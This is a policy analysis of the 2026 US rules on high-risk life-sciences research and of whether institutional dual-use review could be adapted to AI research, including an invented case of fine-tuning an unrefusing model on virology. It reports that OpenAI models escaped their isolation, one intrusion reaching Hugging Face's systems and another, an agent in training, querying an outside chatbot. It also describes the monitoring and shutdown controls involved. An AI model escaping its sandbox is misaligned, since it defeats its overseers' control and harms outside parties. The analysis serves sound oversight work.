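Under the 2014 policy, NIH could have approved a plan for the virologist's avian influenza project. In 2024, the project would probably have gone to the health department as Category 2 research. Now, because she is seeking greater transmissibility, one of the seven outcomes, NIH could not fund it unless reviewers decided that the work could not seriously harm society. Without that decision, a plan would help only if it changed the experiment.

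A foundation could still pay for her study, because the policy bans federal funding for DGOF research but not the research itself. The government acknowledges that stopping all such research would take legislation. Her university would have to report the project each year to its main federal funder of life-science research. An institution without federal money has no such duty, though the government "strongly encouraged" it to set up equivalent oversight and warned that failing to do so might affect its eligibility for federal funding later.

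### Computational biology and AI models

The 2014 policy did not cover computer modelling of a dangerous agent's biology. The 2024 policy encouraged institutions to review computational research, including research that uses AI, if it might produce a model that directly enabled someone to design a PEPP or a new biological agent or toxin. Reviewers would assess the benefits and risks, decide whether the research should go ahead and, if necessary, plan how to share the results and data. The policy encouraged this review regardless of who funded the research, but did not require it.

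The 2026 policy distinguishes physical work from purely computational research. If scientists design an agent on a computer and then propose to make it, the proposal comes under the same rules as any other. Purely computational research, including research that produces software for designing new biological agents or uses such software to design one, is not prohibited unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The policy drops the recommendation that institutions review such models. Instead, OSTP is to convene an interagency group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, with no deadline and no stated power to restrict anything.

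There is a reasonable case for this line, because a design on a computer can't infect anyone until a laboratory makes it. Leading AI executives also favour controls at the physical stage, and Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, signed an open letter asking lawmakers to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. But they signed because they feared that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach. A published model can lower those barriers for people who will never apply for a federal grant. The 2024 policy at least called for institutions to consider this risk before releasing a model.

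### Objections and the government's case

The government argues that the benefits of some research can never justify its risks. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, gave three principles for the policy in a newspaper article quoted by Nextgov: some categories of research are too risky to pursue, the whole biomedical enterprise must assess and monitor risks, and researchers, institutions and funders will be accountable for doing so. NIH promised in its *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) to work closely with scientists on carrying out the policy. The policy also allows for developing essential medical products and countermeasures against biological weapons.

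The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, argued that the broad categories would hamper the country's response to infectious disease and future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the United States should invest in safe facilities and training rather than prohibit useful work. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reported similar warnings from infectious disease experts.

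Some scientists who want tighter rules also fear that the vague wording will complicate matters, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing advocate of stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. Both views appear in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language news report.

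The policy's exception for medical countermeasures is evidence against Gronvall's view of the policy's purpose, but the pause that began in 2025 partly supports her view of the policy's effects. 虎嗅网 reports that 40 projects were still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The 2024 policy had deliberately left the tuberculosis bacterium out of its Category 1 list. Some of the other paused projects were on antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen.

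Dropping the fixed list of agents addresses an old complaint, but scientists can no longer look up whether the policy covers their work. Staff at the 2024 workshop found the rules hard to interpret even with a list, so good guidance from the agencies matters more now.

### Deadlines

The deadlines count from 20 July 2026. The agencies had until 18 October to set up the ITPRB and until 17 November to issue guidance. The November date follows the 120 days given in the policy's implementation section, which NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) also uses, although the policy's introduction allows 180. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to establish their IREs, about two months after the guidance is due.

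It is unclear whether the agencies met the October and November deadlines. In early September, before either date, NIH's policy page still described potential DGOF research as paused. The pause is to end only when the guidance and the board are both in place, and until then IREs cannot send such projects to federal review.

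## Proposals for similar review of AI research, and how far the design carries over

Writers on AI have borrowed the definition of DURC and its list of effects, but few seem to have proposed copying the IRE. Its closest equivalents in AI research developed from a university grant programme and the safety rules of AI companies.

### Borrowing the categories

*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) rewrites each of the seven effects for language models, the systems behind chatbots. Some of the translations are loose. Disrupting a vaccine becomes outpacing countermeasures such as fact-checking and watermarks (hidden marks that identify machine-written text). A pathogen's host range becomes the range of people who can afford to misuse a model, and a population's susceptibility becomes its dependence on generated text and code.

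They conclude that research on language models can count as DURC. But their rewritten list of effects describes what language models do in general, so a committee that used it to sort projects would have to review almost all of them. In biology, NIH expected very few projects to meet the DURC definition, so an IRE could clear most work quickly and concentrate on the rest.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis recommend standard tests for deliberate abuse, trials by independent human testers, checks on training data, watermarks, and rules for dividing responsibility among developers and users, but they do not propose a committee. They want developers to publish the test results alongside the model. They also see symbolic value in the DURC label, as a sign that politicians recognise how much language models affect society.

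*Assessing dual use risks in AI research* (Brenneis, 2025) argues that because AI is difficult to govern, precautions should start early in the research process. That is also the main argument for an IRE. *Dual use concerns in artificial intelligence and the neurosciences* (Krauel and Frewer, 2024) proposes raising awareness among medical researchers and considering a new intergovernmental agency to monitor research in all fields. Both papers use the term "dual use", but they apparently disagree about who should apply it.

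### Stanford's review board

According to *Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of dual use in language technology, ethics boards in machine learning usually review projects that involve human subjects or annotators and rarely consider wider effects on society. Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) to fill this gap. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the program's first year.

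Applicants to a large AI grant programme added a short statement about their project's risks to society and how they would reduce them. The programme first used merit to choose the proposals it wanted to fund. At least two members of a faculty panel then read each of these, one from the project's broad field and one from a different background. The panel's members came from nine departments, from computer science to history. The programme released no money until the applicants had completed the review, but it kept the final decision.

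The panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones to respond to its comments, and eventually supported all 41. Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. In interviews covering 15 projects, only four researchers could name a specific change, though six others had barely started their projects and expected the review to shape them. Some had applied to the programme because it included the review, so they may have been unusually sympathetic to it.

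The panel dealt with dual use fairly often, but less strictly than an IRE would. One team was developing models to analyse remote-sensing images for sustainability work. The team acknowledged that authoritarian states might use such models for surveillance, but thought the added risk was small because those states could already collect their own data. The panel replied that naming a risk does not prevent it, but let the project go ahead without requiring an answer. If an IRE had found a comparable biology project to be DURC, the work would have had to wait for an approved plan.

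Withholding funding brought in people who would not have volunteered. Among survey respondents whose proposals passed without revision, 37% said they would use the ESR again only if they had to.

### Review inside AI companies

Some organisations already have committees that review algorithms. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) reports interviews with 17 people who worked with AI or data science. Eight had such a board at work, including everyone from health organisations and finance companies. Three of the eight boards had no power to make decisions. The two in finance reviewed every model, examined riskier ones in more depth, and had to reach a consensus before approving a model. The researchers chose people who were likely to take part in such work, so the interviews show how boards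 operate but not how common they are.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) starts from corporate practice instead. Internal auditors report directly to a company's board, which gives them some independence from the managers whose work they check. They could examine an AI company's models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or the way the company makes decisions. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining outside specialists with an in-house head of audit. Auditors would normally examine whether the company's controls work, without deciding whether a particular experiment should go ahead, so they could check an IRE's work but would not replace it.

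OpenAI's rules come closer to the review of individual projects. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides the handling of a model into three stages, which are research, use by staff, and release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. An internal safety group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI tightened its requirements after an incident in July in which its research models escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

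An IRE reviews an experiment before it starts, whereas OpenAI's three-stage rule applies once there is a model to move. OpenAI may be extending review to earlier work, as *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. But OpenAI's reviews concern what a model might do and how its users might use it, while an IRE also considers what a stranger might do with the findings. A training method or a set of test questions could spread without passing through OpenAI's stages, because neither is a model.

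*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines how the United States controls dangerous products before anyone sells them. One of its examples is the registration of select agents. Anyone who wants to possess these pathogens must first obtain a certificate from the health department, which requires plans for security, biosafety and emergencies. A company needs this certificate whether or not it receives federal grants. An IRE instead reviews what scientists do with a pathogen once they have it, and what they might learn.

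Stix and colleagues nevertheless recommend a system for AI that looks more like an IRE than a permit. A team of employees would test an advanced model and write a report, and a separate board, preferably made up of outsiders, would decide whether the company could use the model internally. The company would set up both bodies, and the government would not have to approve anything.

### An invented case: training a model on virology

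In an invented case, a safety team at an AI company wants to know how much more dangerous its model would become if a malicious user fine-tuned it (trained it further) on virology. The team plans to take a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests and train it on published papers and laboratory protocols. It will then compare the new version with the original on several hundred questions written by virologists. The company receives no federal money for life-science research.

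The purpose is defensive, but the project will produce a more dangerous model and a set of questions that others could misuse. BlueDot's *Navigating dual-use projects in biosecurity*, a guide for people taking its course, warns that such tests could show malicious actors which models are most useful to them or how to extract harmful answers. None of the three biology policies would require an IRE to review the project, because nobody would handle a pathogen. Suppose the company follows the IRE's steps anyway.

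The 2014 process began with a list of agents. A list of hazardous kinds of training data could serve the same purpose here and would cover this project. It would miss a general model that gained the same knowledge from ordinary training, and critics can fairly object that the dangerous inputs to such models can't be put in a short list. A company could instead list activities that require review, such as removing a model's refusals or building a test of weapons-related skills. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) contains a similar idea for automated research, in which a person would have to give explicit, recorded authorisation before an AI system started a physical experiment or anyone released an AI agent that can modify itself.

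Some AI companies tighten their safeguards when a model's abilities cross a set threshold. Such a threshold would not work as the trigger for review in this case, because the team does not know how capable the fine-tuned model will be until it has done the experiment. A list of activities would be more practical, though the company would have to revise it often. The US government dropped its own list in 2026, which made its rules vaguer.

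For the second test, the original biological effects work better than the rewritten ones, because most of the effects Grinbaum and Adomaitis describe would apply to the company's model even before the team fine-tuned it. The reviewers could ask whether the fine-tuned model would give someone substantial help in making a virus more transmissible or resistant to drugs. That question would cover only biology, so a project on cyberattacks would need its own list.

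The third test, the DURC definition, also carries over reasonably well. NIH's questions about novelty, skill, equipment and countermeasures make sense when asked about a model's answers. The committee could decide, for example, that the fine-tuned model and the questions are DURC but a graph of average scores is not.

The team leader would take the place of the principal investigator and report the project. The committee would learn little from her good intentions. *When Intent Isn't Enough* (Williams-Jones, 2026) argues that a focus on researchers' intentions misses the risks that arise as their work circulates and others put it to new uses. The team leader's report should therefore describe who could obtain the model, the questions and the method, and what they could do with them.

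A company has a better chance than a university of noticing an unreported project, because the work runs on its own computers. It can monitor them more closely than any IRE could watch a laboratory bench. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI monitors all use of its most advanced models during research and can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order. But in September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job.

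The committee would need people who understand virology, machine learning, computer security and biosecurity. The company's only virologists might be on the team under review, in which case they would have to step aside. The 2014 policy allowed institutions to use an outside committee, and several AI companies could share one if they trusted it with their secrets.

The plan would be fairly easy to write. The team could train the model on isolated machines, limit access to named staff, delete the model after the tests, keep the questions private and publish only overall scores. The plan should require the team to stop and report back if the model performs much better than expected. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) illustrates why one review is not enough. When staff began using a model built for long tasks, it failed in ways that earlier tests had not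 caught, and the company paused access. The IRE's rule that PIs must report changes would suit such cases, but its yearly review of plans would be too slow.

### Who approves the plan, and what makes the company obey

Under the 2014 policy, the team would now send its plan to a funding agency, which could cut off funding if the institution broke the rules. The most serious obstacle to copying the IRE is that there is no such agency here. Most AI developers rely on private money, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede that, partly for this reason, DURC rules for AI would lack "teeth".

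Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could use permission to hire staff or interns in place of a grant. Computing time would probably work better for an AI team, which cannot train a model without it. These measures would make the team obey the company's committee, but would not stop senior managers from overruling or abolishing the committee.

Only the law could bind the company itself, and existing laws do so only partly. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined the rules in force or proposed in January 2026. Laws in California and New York explicitly address models that companies use internally, and the European Union's AI Act appears to cover them too. But both state laws leave key terms undefined, and they require companies to send regulators summaries of the risks instead of the underlying test data. The European law exempts systems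 developed and used solely for scientific research, which might include the virology model. None of the obligations Kwon and Casper describe would require an outsider to approve the team's plan.

These laws influence what companies write down. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). A permit like the one for select agents would go further, because a company could not lawfully hold certain models without it. The government could make a working review committee a condition of the permit, which would bind private developers without requiring an official to review every experiment. The permit system would require new legislation and civil servants able to judge the applications.

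Outside assessors could provide some of the independence that a funding agency does. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. The rules include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But OpenAI set up this arrangement itself, whereas a university has no say in how its funder reviews a plan. A national board such as the ITPRB would be more independent of the company, if it could recruit people who understand the newest models.

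### Whether review would take too long

The 2014 rules allowed up to 150 days between a DURC finding and an approved plan. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, a company could replace a model before the team that wanted to test it received approval. While the team waited to measure the model's risks, customers could keep using it.

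But the 150 days are a maximum, and the institution has up to 90 of them to draft its plan. A company committee that met every week could finish a draft much sooner. It could also approve a standing plan for a class of tests and review only the projects that depart from it. Gomez and colleagues point out that access controls and decision procedures change more slowly than models, so reviews of them stay useful longer. If a test is important enough, the company could delay the release until the team has finished.

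These measures largely resolve the complaint about time when the committee is inside the company. An outside approver would be slower because it would have more to learn about each project, but the ITPRB's 30-day limit for urgent cases suggests that a few weeks may be feasible.

### Reviewers with a stake, and reviews that change nothing

Reviewers employed by an AI company would have an interest in its success. University reviewers have a similar conflict, but a company may have far more money at stake in a single model. The people Hadley and colleagues interviewed described financial pressure as the greatest obstacle to responsible AI work. Hadley and colleagues also note that several large technology companies set up highly publicized teams for such work and later dismantled them.

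Some evidence suggests that an internal body can resist commercial pressure. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over OpenAI's structure, quotes court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board. Kolter said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Its members are on the nonprofit's board, so they are further from the product teams than a committee of employees would be. A company IRE would be more credible if it reported to such a body and included outsiders.

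In the virology case, the conflict could also make the committee too strict. Managers could welcome a security reason for refusing the experiment, because it might show that the company's product is dangerous. The IRE's internal appeal would help only if someone outside the management chain heard it. The law could also require the company to tell a regulator whenever it refuses a safety study.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, argue that when an ethics review has no power to stop anything, organisations can treat the paperwork as a substitute for changing their decisions. They write mainly about military uses of AI and want a veto that applies at thresholds set in advance, with appeals and protection against retaliation. Their mathematical model assumes that a veto is fully enforceable, so it illustrates their argument but does not test it.

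Stanford's experience is mixed on this point. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals, which may suggest a formality, but in 26 of the 35 small projects it identified risks that the applicants had not mentioned. The statement took about a page, and none of the researchers interviewed wanted it shorter. Grinbaum and Adomaitis blame the weak influence of the biology guidelines partly on their wording, which had scientists consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible". A company could avoid some of these problems with a short form and specific questions, and it could give its committee the power to stop a project. It could also publish how often the committee changed or refused a project.
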